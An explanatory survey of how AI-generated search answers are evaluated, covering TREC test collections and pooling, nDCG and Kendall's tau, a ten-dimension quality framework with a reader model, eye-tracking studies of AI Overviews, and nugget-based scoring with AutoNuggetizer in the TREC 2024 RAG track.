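# Conversational search and generative information retrieval: how AI answers are evaluated

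## From ranked results to written answers

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that deals with finding what people need in large stores of text. Its most familiar product is the web search engine, which for most of its history took a few typed words and returned a ranked list of links. Since about 2023, search companies have added answers a few paragraphs long, which a language model writes for each query, usually with links to its sources. These answers sometimes appear above the list and sometimes replace it. A system that replies this way is called an answer engine. Many also hold a conversation, so the user can ask a follow-up question and the system can ask what the user meant.

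Researchers have measured the quality of search results since the 1960s and have become good at it, but nearly all of their methods assume a list of items that existed before the query. A written answer is a single text composed after the query.

### How many people use answer engines

The most widely used answer engines are Google's. AI Overviews puts a generated summary above the ordinary results, and AI Mode is a separate search page that answers at length and takes follow-up questions. In *I/O 2026*, his speech to developers in May 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and that AI Mode, one year after its launch, had more than 1 billion. PPC Land (2026) reported Google data showing that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that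 Google's chatbot app, Gemini, passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. Also in October, Pichai told investors that Google was merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search into one experience, and that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional ones, according to *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala).

Those are the company's own figures, and its "users" may include people who scrolled straight past an AI Overview, which appears whether or not anyone asked for it. Surveys come closer to measuring what people notice. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults told the Pew Research Center in August 2026 that they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. According to a reprint in Inland News Today (2026), 59% see them often or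 extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, though some of the rise may come from people noticing them more. That share is 76% among adults under 30 and 33% among those 65 and older. Another 9% of US adults could not say how often they see the summaries.

Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports on reading summaries rather than just seeing them, and 60% of respondents in February 2026 said they ever did so. Chatbot use has also grown. Guskin and Schreier's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports from Pew's polling that 49% of US adults had used a chatbot by 2026, up from 33% in 2024.

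### The test collection

The older method goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian who, with colleagues at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, compared indexing schemes. According to Voorhees's *TREC* (2007), their findings were controversial at the time, but researchers now remember the tests mainly for how Cleverdon ran them.

Cleverdon built what researchers now call a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of topics and a set of relevance judgments. Each topic states something a person wants to know and has a query to go with it. The judgments record which documents a human assessor found relevant to which topic. A researcher can run the queries through any search system, look up each returned document in the judgments and compute a score without involving users. Cleverdon's collection had 1,400 documents and 225 requests, few enough for people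 to go through everything.

By 1990, research groups were using different data and different measures, so nobody could combine their findings, and the collections were so small that commercial operators doubted the results would hold at their scale. In 1991 the US defense research agency DARPA asked NIST to build a large collection. NIST agreed and proposed an accompanying workshop, which became the Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC. It began in 1992, and NIST's *About TREC* lists speeding the transfer of technology from research labs into products as one of its goals. Each yearly TREC is divided into tasks called tracks. In a track, the organizers release documents and topics, and participating groups send back ranked lists. One system's complete output for all the topics is called a run. NIST assessors judge the documents, and NIST scores the runs.

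A standard TREC collection had around a million documents and 50 topics, so judging every document for every topic would have taken some 50 million decisions. Random sampling doesn't help, because relevant documents are so rare that a sample of any reasonable size would contain almost none. TREC instead used pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975. For each topic, the organizers merge the top 100 documents from every run, remove the duplicates and have an assessor read only that pool. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant.

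Counting unjudged documents as not relevant sometimes misclassifies relevant ones. But search systems put the documents most likely to be relevant first, so a relevant document that no participating system ranked in its top 100 should be rare. Voorhees accepted that this argument weakens as collections grow, and reported that pooling could not be relied on to produce reusable judgments for sets of many millions of web pages.

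Test collections are built to be reused. A group with a new idea can test it against old judgments in an afternoon, and anyone else can repeat the test. The SMART group at Cornell University kept frozen copies of the systems it entered in the first eight TRECs and ran every copy on every year's collection. The latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. Raw scores from different years could not have shown this, because the topics differ in difficulty from year to year.

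The method was a simplification even before generated answers appeared. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) lists its assumptions: that relevance means being on the topic, that one document's relevance does not depend on the others, that one assessor's judgments can stand for everybody's, and that a single query can stand for a need. The last is plainly false, since studies have found more than fifty phrasings for the same need. The paper also cites Turpin and Scholer (2006), whose work suggested that test-collection scores may be a poor guide to how real searches go. The method's merit was that it made comparisons inexpensive and repeatable.

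### Scoring a list, and comparing two rankings of systems

The simplest scores are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Neither accounts for the order of the results, which matters to a user who has to scroll past irrelevant ones. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does account for order.

Suppose assessors grade documents from 0 (useless) to 3 (excellent), and a system returns three documents with grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order. The discounted gain is the total after dividing each grade by the base-2 logarithm of one plus its rank. The same calculation is then done for the best possible order, 3, 2, 0.

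| Rank | Divisor | Grade in the system's order | Adds | Grade in the ideal order | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.262 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 | | 4.262 |

The score is 4 divided by 4.262, or about 0.94. (Some software replaces the grade with 2 to the power of the grade, minus one, which gives 0.96.) The system loses little because it ranked the best document first and put only one bad result before the next good one.

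Suppose a newer system returns a document that no assessor has seen, followed by the documents with grades 3 and 2. The unjudged document counts as 0, so the sum is 0 + 1.893 + 1 = 2.893, and the score falls to 0.68. If the unseen document deserves a 3, the newer system's list is perfect and its true score is 1. The pooling rule causes this error, which is tolerable as long as unjudged documents are few.

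A test collection exists to rank systems, so any change in method (other assessors, fewer topics, cheaper judgments) raises the question of whether the ranking stays the same. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If human assessors rank four systems A, B, C, D and a cheaper method ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs agree and one (B and C) is swapped, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

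Tau depends on how many systems are compared. Forty systems form 780 pairs, so two rankings that differ only by a swap of two adjacent systems have a tau of 0.997. Swapping the two best systems also lowers tau by as much as swapping the two worst, although somebody choosing a system to deploy would care only about the swap at the top.

### Kinds of search

Test collections developed around one kind of request, the search for information on a topic, but people searching the web wanted other things as well. Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), based on work at the search engine AltaVista, sorted queries by intent. In a navigational search, the user wants to reach a particular site, as with the query "american airlines home". In an informational search, the user wants to read about something, such as "Scoville heat units". In a transactional search, the user wants to do something on the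 web, such as shop or download a file.

Broder's pop-up survey, with 3,190 valid replies, suggested that about 25% of searches were navigational, 39% informational and 36% transactional. His own reading of 400 logged queries gave 20%, 48% and 30%. Neither method is very reliable, since only about one in ten people answered the pop-up and Broder himself said that guessing intent from a query is usually "a wild guess". But both put informational searches at less than half of the total, which was his point against the classic model.

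Broder also wrote that informational searches seek material in static form, meaning that the "target document is not created in response to the user query". Answer engines do create it. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a fourth kind, the synthetic search, with examples such as whether society should invest in renewable energy or whether to get life insurance. The answer to such a search is likely to be scattered over many pages, and the user wants the system to condense it.

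This need may not be new. Almost 15% of the people in Broder's survey wanted a good collection of links on their subject rather than one best site, and at least some of them must have planned to read several pages and draw their own conclusions. Now the system combines the sources for them. The category is still useful for evaluation, because topics that one good page can settle don't test whether a system combines sources well.

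Search has also become conversational. Zamani, Trippas and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Information Seeking*, attribute this to better machine understanding of language and to consumer devices that people can talk to. Following earlier work, they say a conversational system should let either side take the lead, remember what the user said before, and help the user work out what they need. Conversations are hard to evaluate with test collections because the second question depends on how the system answered the first. Two systems that start from the same query soon face different questions, so no one can write all the queries beforehand.

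### Two orders of work, and two meanings of one term

Most answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which combines a search component with a language model. Usually the system searches first and adds the passages it finds to the model's input along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Alternatively, the model writes first, and the system then searches for documents that support each statement. Systems can also alternate between the two steps, using a drafted passage as the next query and the search results to write the next draft.

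Citations look the same on the screen whether the system retrieves pages before or after writing, but they mean different things. A page retrieved beforehand was at least in the model's input as it wrote, whereas a page retrieved afterward had no part in producing the sentence and was cited only because it seemed to match.

"Generative information retrieval" has two meanings in the research literature. In this survey it means answering a query with newly written text based on retrieved sources. Other researchers use it for a search engine in which a neural network produces the identifiers of existing documents, such as page titles or web addresses, without looking them up in a conventional index. Such a system still returns a list of documents, so, as Alaofi and colleagues note, the old evaluation methods still work on it. The one new problem is that the network can produce an identifier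 for a document that does not exist.

### Where the old method breaks

The first steps of a test-collection experiment need little change when the system being tested is an answer engine. The documents can stay the same, the topics need to include some synthetic questions, and the run file must hold text instead of document identifiers.

The next step is to look up the answer's relevance judgment, but it has none. Assessors judged documents that already existed, whereas the system has only just generated this answer and may word it differently if it answers the same query again. Under the pooling rule, a single unjudged document at the top lowered a perfect list's score to 0.68 in the worked example. Here the entire output is unjudged, so under the same rule every answer from every new system scores zero on every topic, however good it is.

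Deeper pools would not solve this problem. Pooling worked because all the systems searched the same finite collection and kept finding the same documents, so judgments made for one system could be reused for the next. But two answer engines almost never write the same paragraph. Alaofi and colleagues describe an answer engine as in effect searching the infinite set of all the texts it could write, of which people could judge only a tiny fraction.

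Assessors could read every new answer from scratch. This gives sound results once, but each change to a system requires another round of reading, and later researchers get no judgments they can reuse. Systems can also be compared using ratings and clicks from live users, but Gienapp and colleagues describe such tests as slow, expensive and hard for others to reproduce. Much current work tries to restore reuse, either by judging the facts in an answer, which can recur in different wording, or by having a language model do the repeated reading. *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (Allan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) lists evaluation first among eight research directions drawn up by 44 specialists at a July 2024 workshop.

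The discount in nDCG also doesn't carry over, because it models a person losing patience while moving down a list, and a single written answer has no ranks to discount. It has to be replaced with a model of how people read an answer.

Gienapp and colleagues use the information scientist Pertti Vakkari's four-step account of searching, in which a person formulates a query, selects sources, works through them, and combines what they found. Traditional search engines helped only with selecting sources, but answer engines do every step after the query. Evaluators of ranked lists could ignore mistakes in reading or combining sources because users made them. Now the system makes those mistakes, often where the user can't see them.

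Researchers can still use a test collection to evaluate the search component of a RAG system, because that component takes a query and returns documents. But Alaofi and colleagues doubt that nDCG is the right score for it, because a language model can read much further down the list than most people would. They suggest that recall may fit better.

A system can retrieve the right source and still give a wrong answer, as a chatbot on Air Canada's website did. A customer, Jake Moffatt, asked about reduced fares for bereavement, and the chatbot told him that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of his ticket being issued. The reply linked to the airline's own page, which correctly said that he had to apply in advance, so a test of retrieval alone would have missed the error. Air Canada refused the claim and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. A tribunal in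 British Columbia found for Moffatt, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

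## What makes a good answer: quality dimensions and a model of the reader

Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a reply that was on topic, easy to understand and linked to the right page, but wrong about the refund. A single relevance score can't separate those strengths from the error. Gienapp and colleagues therefore split the quality of an answer into ten dimensions. They also model how a person reads an answer, and use that model to combine ratings of individual statements into one score.

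### Objectives taken from the steps of a search

The framework starts from Vakkari's four steps of searching and turns each of the three that an answer engine now does for the user into an objective for the system.

- **Retrieval** comes from selecting sources. The system should find sources that are relevant, varied, informative and correct.
- **Grounding** comes from working through them. What the system writes should match what the sources say. It can fail by distorting something in a source or by adding something that no source contains.
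- **Presentation** comes from combining. The answer should be concise, uniform in style and understandable to the person who asked.

The framework leaves out query formulation because the user does that. Its objectives apply to the finished answer, and it doesn't test the search component and the language model separately. An engineer can therefore learn from a low grounding score what is wrong with the answer, but not necessarily which component to fix.

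### Ten dimensions

Gienapp and colleagues collected ten dimensions of utility, or ways an answer can be useful, from earlier research on search, question answering and summarization. Five describe the answer as a whole, and the other five describe single statements. A statement is any passage, from a phrase to a paragraph, that makes a claim relevant to the question. The table gives an invented example of failure on each dimension, using one of the paper's example questions, whether to get life insurance.

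| Group | Dimension | Applies to | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Logical | Answer | Compares the prices of term and whole-life policies, and only at the end explains what these are |
| Coherence | Stylistic | Answer | Switches halfway from plain advice to the language of a sales brochure |
| Coverage | Broad | Answer | Discusses only parents of young children |
| Coverage | Deep | Answer | Lists debts, dependents and cost in one line and explains none of them |
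| Consistency | External | Statement | Says smokers pay three times as much, where the cited page says twice |
| Consistency | Internal | Answer | Advises single people against a policy, then recommends one for every adult |
| Correctness | Factual | Statement | Says a ten-year policy still pays out if the holder dies in year twelve |
| Correctness | Topical | Statement | Gives accurate figures for the cost of car insurance |
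| Clarity | Language | Statement | Recommends a "convertible level-premium product" to a first-time buyer |
| Clarity | Content | Statement | Says "experts recommend ten times your salary" without saying which experts |

Some of these dimensions are narrower than their names suggest. An answer can be internally consistent and still report conflicting views, as long as it explains the conflict. Language clarity is mostly about whether the wording suits the person asking, and has little to do with fluency, which language models already have.

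Coverage and correctness belong to the retrieval objective, consistency to grounding, and coherence and clarity to presentation. Correctness fits less neatly than the others because a false statement can come from retrieving a bad source or from misstating a good one, and the second is a failure of grounding.

The list came from a literature survey, so it was unclear whether ordinary people could apply it. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 420 online workers in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. Each of 65 TREC topics had six answers, three by human writers and three by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The workers saw two answers at a time and chose, for example, which one "is easier to follow" (logical coherence) or "explains things more in detail" (deep coverage). The researchers collected 47,320 judgments for about $3,700 and found such comparisons reliable and cost-effective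 compared with rating answers one at a time. They also caution against asking only which answer is better overall, because earlier research had found that people's overall ratings tend to neglect factuality and consistency.

The workers judged only six of the ten dimensions. They did not judge external consistency or factual correctness, which would have required a close comparison with the sources, or the two kinds of clarity, which depend on user needs that the topics don't describe. All four of these dimensions apply to single statements. The workers did judge the remaining statement dimension, topical correctness, but for whole answers, by choosing the one that better answered the query. The study therefore supports the half of the framework that rates whole answers, but provides little evidence about the ratings of single statements.

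### Why matching a source differs from being correct

Suppose an answer engine retrieves a 1995 encyclopedia page that lists Pluto as one of nine planets. If the answer cites that page and says the solar system has nine planets, it matches its source but is wrong, because astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006. If it cites the same page but says there are eight planets, it is correct even though its source contradicts it. An assessor who only compares statements with their citations would pass the first answer and fail the second.

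The two errors also have different remedies. The first system needs better sources, and the second needs a citation that backs what it wrote.

Assessors can judge external consistency by reading a statement next to its source. Judging factual correctness takes knowledge of the world, and Gienapp and colleagues note that fact-checking remains hard outside small studies in particular fields. Evaluators often settle for verifiability, which asks whether a statement can be traced to a reliable reference. This is more practical, but someone still has to decide which references are reliable. An outdated page that lists nine planets counts as support for that number unless somebody rules the page out. Measures of citation support avoid this decision by considering only whether the source backs the statement.

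### The reader model and its formula

Once assessors have rated the statements, an evaluator has to combine the ratings. Gienapp and colleagues follow a 2011 analysis by Ben Carterette and build a user model from three parts: what each item is worth to the user, how far the user reads, and how the two are combined. In nDCG, the document grades represent the first part and the logarithmic discount represents the second.

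People leave a list of links when they are satisfied or when going on isn't worth the effort. Reading a few paragraphs takes little effort, so the framework assumes that readers of a generated answer mostly stop because they have what they wanted or because the answer is plainly no good. When Gienapp and colleagues wrote, there were no dedicated studies of people reading generated answers, so they turned to research on ordinary documents. That literature describes six habits, and the model keeps three of them:

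- People read statements in order.
- Their attention fades as they go.
- They stop when they have read enough.

The model leaves out the findings that people pay more attention after a relevant passage and look hardest near the words of their query. It also leaves out the skipping of irrelevant passages, on the grounds that an irrelevant statement receives no credit anyway. But a reader who skips a useless paragraph reaches the next one with more patience left than the model assumes.

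Let g(i) be the gain of statement i, meaning its rated usefulness, and let p(j) be the probability that the reader stops right after statement j. A reader sees statement i if they stop there or anywhere later, so the chance of reading it is p(i) + p(i+1) + … + p(k), where k is the number of statements. Expected total utility is the sum of each statement's gain times that chance:

U = g(1) × [p(1) + … + p(k)] + g(2) × [p(2) + … + p(k)] + … + g(k) × p(k)

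Suppose an answer has three statements, and the reader stops after the first with probability 0.2, after the second with probability 0.3 and after the third with probability 0.5. Everyone then reads the first statement, 80% read the second and 50% read the third. The table compares two answers that contain the same statements in different orders.

| Statement | Chance of stopping after it | Chance of reading it | Gain in answer A | Adds | Gain in answer B | Adds |
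|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 2.0 | | 2.8 |

Answer B scores higher because it puts the most useful statement first, as news articles do. B would score at least as high as A whatever the stopping probabilities, because a reader is never more likely to reach a later statement than an earlier one.

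The discount in nDCG fits the same formula and is equivalent to assuming that 63% of readers reach the second item and 50% the third. Gienapp and colleagues think that measures of this kind suit generated answers, but they say it is unclear whether a logarithmic discount describes how people read them.

The formula simplifies how people read. The evaluator fixes the stopping probabilities in advance, so a reader who gets a full answer from the first statement is as likely to read on as one who has learned nothing. Each statement's gain is also independent of the others, so an answer that makes the same good point three times gets credit three times. To avoid rewarding repetition, Gienapp and colleagues suggest borrowing from α-nDCG, an older measure that rewards a ranked list for covering different aspects of a topic. Unless assessors give negative gains, a false statement lowers the score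 no more than an irrelevant one, and useless text at the end of an answer doesn't lower it at all.

### Other ways to score an answer

As early as 2011, Tetsuya Sakai and colleagues asked how to evaluate a search engine that returns text. They proposed showing users short relevant facts, called nuggets, instead of whole documents, but did not consider condensing the facts into one written answer.

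Sakai's SWAN framework (2023) also divides an answer into nuggets. According to Gienapp and colleagues, it scores the nuggets on 20 criteria and averages the scores. Most of the criteria correspond to one of the ten dimensions. Others, such as how engaging a system is and whether the exchange can recover after a mistake, are included because SWAN is meant for conversations. Gienapp and colleagues also left out SWAN's criteria for toxicity and for robustness to changes in the input, because these don't measure how well an answer condenses its sources. They describe SWAN as motivated mainly by practicality, while their own list is based on a user model.

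A plain average ignores order, so it gives answers A and B the same score of 1. Adding a fourth, worthless statement to answer B lowers its average from 1 to 0.75, while its expected total utility stays at 2.8. Evaluators who worry about long-winded answers might therefore prefer the average, but those who care about what comes first need a measure that gives weight to position.

Another approach, EXAM, gives the answer to a question-answering program and counts how many multiple-choice questions the program then gets right, rather than rating the text itself. This is quick to repeat, but it doesn't show what is wrong with a weak answer, and the score depends on which program is used.

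All of these methods score one answer at a time and need either people or software to do the rating. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2024), in *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR*, assumed that language models would do most of the rating and that people would check samples. They wanted methods that agree with human assessors, that a person can audit, and that need no human input for each new query. Of the five methods they tested, four ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The fifth, based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), used an older language model, BERT.

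Arabzadeh and Clarke tested each method on passages that TREC assessors had already graded for 97 queries. They took pairs in which the assessors had graded one passage higher than the other, and counted how often each method produced the same order, the opposite order or a tie.

| Method | What the software does | Needs an example of a good answer | Can a person audit it? | Agreement with the human order |
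|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary relevance | Labels the answer relevant or not | No | Yes | Few disagreements, many ties |
| Graded relevance | Chooses one of several grades | No | Yes, but people interpret grades differently | More agreement, fewer ties, slightly more disagreement |
| Subtopics | Lists about five subtopics of the query, then checks the answer for each | No | Yes | Similar to graded relevance |
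| Embeddings | Turns the answer and the example into lists of numbers and measures their similarity | Yes | Only indirectly | Better than the three above, no ties |
| Pairwise preference | Chooses the better of two answers | Yes | Yes | Best overall |

Arabzadeh and Clarke then applied the methods to generated answers from four language models, using GPT-4 as the grader wherever a method needed one. Each model also had a "liar" version, which was instructed to give wrong answers. Binary and graded relevance could not separate GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored higher on subtopics, and pairwise preferences showed a larger gap between the two models. Preferences also separated the honest versions from the liars most clearly, but they required the most work, because each answer may need many comparisons. Arabzadeh and Clarke considered subtopics a reasonable compromise, and preferences the best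 choice where a good example answer exists.

Of the ten dimensions, these methods mostly measure topical correctness and, with subtopics, broad coverage. Arabzadeh and Clarke deliberately left out factual correctness, arguing that a separate component should check every fact in an answer, including those that don't affect its relevance. The liars still scored lower, probably because GPT-4 could answer such simple queries correctly, but that is little help with errors the grader can't detect.

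The evidence has other limits, most of them stated in the paper. The agreement figures are for existing passages, and a human study of generated answers was still to come. On one of the two query sets, GPT-4 as grader almost always preferred its own answers to a passage from the assessors' top group, though its answers may well have been better.

### How people read generated answers

By 2026 researchers had recorded people reading AI answers, so we can check the model's assumptions that readers go in order, lose attention and stop when satisfied against how people actually read. But researchers did these studies for other purposes, and each is relevant to only part of the model.

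The best measurements come from *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of 36 people, mostly young and highly educated. It recorded their eye movements on copies of Google result pages with an AI Overview at the top. Participants looked at the overview for 27 seconds on average and at the ten ranked results for 15, although the results filled 2.7 times as much space. Per word, they spent 170 milliseconds on the overview, 100 on the first ranked result and 36 on the seventh. Attention does fade down a results page, and the generated answer now gets the largest share. The study doesn't report the order in which people read within the overview.

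It offers only weak evidence that readers stop once they are satisfied. If they do, simple tasks should keep them in the overview and harder ones should send them down to the links. When the task was to recall facts, people spent 33 seconds on the overview and 14 on the results. When it was to understand something, they spent 26 and 19 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But when it was to analyze, they again spent clearly longer on the overview, 26 seconds compared with 14. The number of tasks of each type was also unequal, so the pattern may come from the particular topics.

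In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had 59 crowd workers question chatbots about topics of their choice while a webcam estimated, about ten times a second, which character they were looking at. On average, the early part of an answer received more attention than the rest, as the model assumes. But people reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over what they had read, while with longer answers they moved slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. Individual readers also jumped back and forth. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then returned to earlier text, and some hardly read the answer.

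The formula still works when people reread, because it uses only the chance that someone reads a statement at all. It also works for average scores when readers differ, because it is a sum, so averaging many readers' scores gives the same result as using their average chances of reading each statement. Answer length is a more serious problem. If people finish short answers but linger at the start of long ones, the chance of reading the third statement depends on how much text surrounds it, and one fixed set of stopping probabilities can't be right for both lengths.

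This study is a poor test of when people stop. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate every answer before asking the next question, so they had less reason to leave early than someone searching at home. Webcam tracking is also much less precise than laboratory equipment.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, avoided webcams by blurring the text, so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. Their 300 participants chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies, which averaged about 135 words. Participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of the replies, even though the instructions told them to read both carefully. This fits both fading attention and stopping early, although a person choosing between two texts can stop as soon as one is clearly worse, and a person with a question can't. Participants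 went back to a text they had left in 54% of trials, which is probably also more common when comparing two replies than when reading one.

Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*, a study of ordinary searching by people in search marketing, reports that most users stopped after the top third of an overview and that 86% skimmed quickly. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews* gives the median scroll depth as 30%. Scrolling shows only which text was on the screen, and the readers of such studies have a commercial interest in what gets seen. Still, the study suggests that readers stop much earlier than in the worked example, where half of them reach the end.

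The choice of stopping probabilities can decide which system wins. Suppose one answer has a single statement with a gain of 3, and another has three statements with gains of 1, 1 and 2. The short answer scores 3 whatever the stopping probabilities are. If everyone reads to the end, the longer answer scores 4 and wins. If half of the readers leave after the first statement and the rest finish, it scores 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 and loses. By choosing the stopping probabilities, an evaluator therefore also chooses how much to favor brief answers over thorough ones.

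## Completeness: counting the facts an answer contains

Two of the ten dimensions in the previous section, broad and deep coverage, are about what an answer leaves out. To score them, an assessor needs a list of what a good answer would contain. Researchers call each item on the list a nugget, a single fact that an assessor can mark as present or absent. TREC now measures the completeness of written answers mainly by counting nuggets.

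### Definition questions in 2003

The method comes from TREC's 2003 question-answering track. Its main task, according to NIST's *Proceedings*, had factoid, list and definition questions. A factoid question, such as "Who did Abraham Lincoln marry?", calls for one short answer, which is either right or wrong. A definition question asks who somebody was or what something is, and two good responses may have almost no sentences in common.

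Voorhees's overview of the track set out a procedure for definition questions, which Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) paraphrase in *The Great Nugget Recall*. The assessor first lists the nuggets and decides which are vital, meaning a response can't be good without them. The assessor then reads every response and marks which nuggets it contains. The 2003 score also allowed each response about 100 characters per nugget found and penalized longer ones.

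Test collections became harder to reuse when systems began writing new text for each answer. Nuggets restore some of that reuse, because a list made for earlier systems can also be used to score a new one. But checking every answer against the list takes a lot of work. In TREC's 2024 evaluation of answer engines, each topic had about 14 nuggets and 45 answers, which required some 630 decisions.

### How AutoNuggetizer works

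Pradeep and colleagues built AutoNuggetizer so that a language model could write the list of facts and match answers against it. They tested it in TREC's Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) track, which began in 2024. The organizers chose 301 queries from Bing's logs that need more than a sentence or two to answer, such as "why was dame van winkle portrayed so negatively". Systems had to answer in at most 400 words, using a collection of 113 million web passages.

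The track had three tasks. In the retrieval task, groups returned a ranked list of passages. In the augmented generation task, the organizers gave everyone the same 100 passages for each query, so the systems only had to write the answers. In the full RAG task, groups also did their own searching. Comparing the last two tasks suggests how much a group's own search adds. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) found that full RAG entries in general did no better than augmented generation entries, so the organizers' passages seem to have been good enough.

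AutoNuggetizer works in five steps:

1. **Gather relevant passages.** The software takes every passage with a grade of at least "related" to the query. The grades come either from NIST assessors or from UMBRELA, a program that has a language model grade passages. (How far to trust such grades is a matter for the section on language models as judges.)
2. **Extract nuggets.** OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the passages ten at a time and updates a list that starts out empty. Each nugget has 1 to 12 words, and the list can hold at most 30, in order of importance.
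3. **Label them.** GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is worth having but not essential. The software keeps the 20 most important.
4. **Match them to the answer.** For each nugget, GPT-4o decides whether the answer supports it, partly supports it or does not support it. "Support" here means only that the answer contains the fact. Whether a cited source backs the answer is a separate question.
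5. **Score.** The software divides the number of fully supported nuggets by the number on the list.

The last step produces two main scores. Let p(i) be 1 if the answer fully supports nugget i, and 0 otherwise. Then

All-strict = sum of p(i) over all nuggets / number of nuggets

Vital-strict = sum of p(i) over the vital nuggets / number of vital nuggets

A run's score is its average over all topics, and vital-strict is the track's primary measure. The table shows how GPT-4o matched five of the nuggets that AutoNuggetizer wrote for the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade" against an answer.

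| Nugget | Label | Match | p(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Supported | 1 |
| African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | Not supported | 0 |
| African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly supported | 0 |
| African rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Supported | 1 |
| African rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | Partly supported | 0 |

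The answer fully supports two of the four vital nuggets, so its vital-strict score is 2/4, or 0.5. All-strict counts all five nuggets, so that score is 2/5, or 0.4. Pradeep and colleagues also defined versions that give half credit for partial support, which would raise the scores to 0.625 and 0.6.

Both scores count a nugget in the last sentence as much as one in the first, which is equivalent to assuming, in the previous section's reader model, that everyone reads to the end. Unlike that model's formula, they give no extra credit for repeating a point.

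### One answer, two lists

Those five nuggets come from the query's full automatic list of 15, nine of which are vital. GPT-4o labeled four of those nine as supported by the answer, for a vital-strict score of 0.44.

NIST assessors also made a list for this query. They started from 30 unlabeled nuggets that the software had drafted, then added, deleted and merged nuggets while consulting the relevant documents. Their final list had 18 nuggets, six of them vital. They found one of those six in the same answer, which gives a score of 0.17.

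Part of the gap comes from differences in which facts were labeled vital. Three of the assessors' six vital facts were that African rulers formed alliances with European traders, encouraged the traders to come to their ports, and transported captives to coastal forts. When GPT-4o made a list from the documents that the assessors considered relevant, it labeled all three "okay".

Some of the remaining difference comes from how nuggets were matched to the answer. The nugget about coastal forts appears word for word on both full lists. The answer says that rulers took captives to the coast but doesn't mention forts. GPT-4o counted this as support and the assessor didn't. For the firearms nugget, the assessor accepted the answer's mention of guns and weapons among the goods that rulers received, while GPT-4o counted it as only partial support. Both readings are defensible, and with so few vital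 nuggets, each one changes the score a good deal.

### How far the software agrees with assessors

NIST received 146 runs for the two writing tasks in 2024 but could judge only each group's two highest-priority runs, 45 in all. The assessors completed 56 topics. For 36 of them, they edited the software's draft list, which took about an hour per topic. For the other 20, they wrote the list from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per topic. They did all the matching by hand, without seeing the software's labels.

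Pradeep and colleagues then ranked the 45 runs by vital-strict twice, once with every step automated and once with the assessors' lists and matches. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.887 for the topics with edited lists and 0.727 for those with lists written from scratch. Ignoring ties, the two methods ordered about 56 of the 990 pairs of runs differently in the first case and about 135 in the second.

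Some of the drop is due to the smaller number of topics, because tau also fell to 0.826 when Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the edited topics. The rest may come from anchoring, since an assessor who starts with the software's draft is likely to finish with a similar list, which would inflate the agreement. The 0.727 figure is therefore the better guide to how the software compares with people working independently, though it comes from only 20 topics.

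Agreement on single topics was much lower. Pradeep and colleagues calculated tau for each topic separately, and the averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the score and the kind of list. For vital-strict scores and edited lists, the average was 0.49, which means the two methods ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently.

The software can be unreliable on each topic and still rank systems well, because many of its errors average out. If an error is as likely to help a system as to hurt it, averaging over 36 topics reduces its typical size to about a sixth. An error that affects every system alike doesn't change the ranking. GPT-4o made errors of this second kind on the edited lists, where it marked 18.7% of nuggets as partly supported, compared with 6.6% for the assessors. Partial support earns nothing under strict scoring, so the scores were too low for every system.

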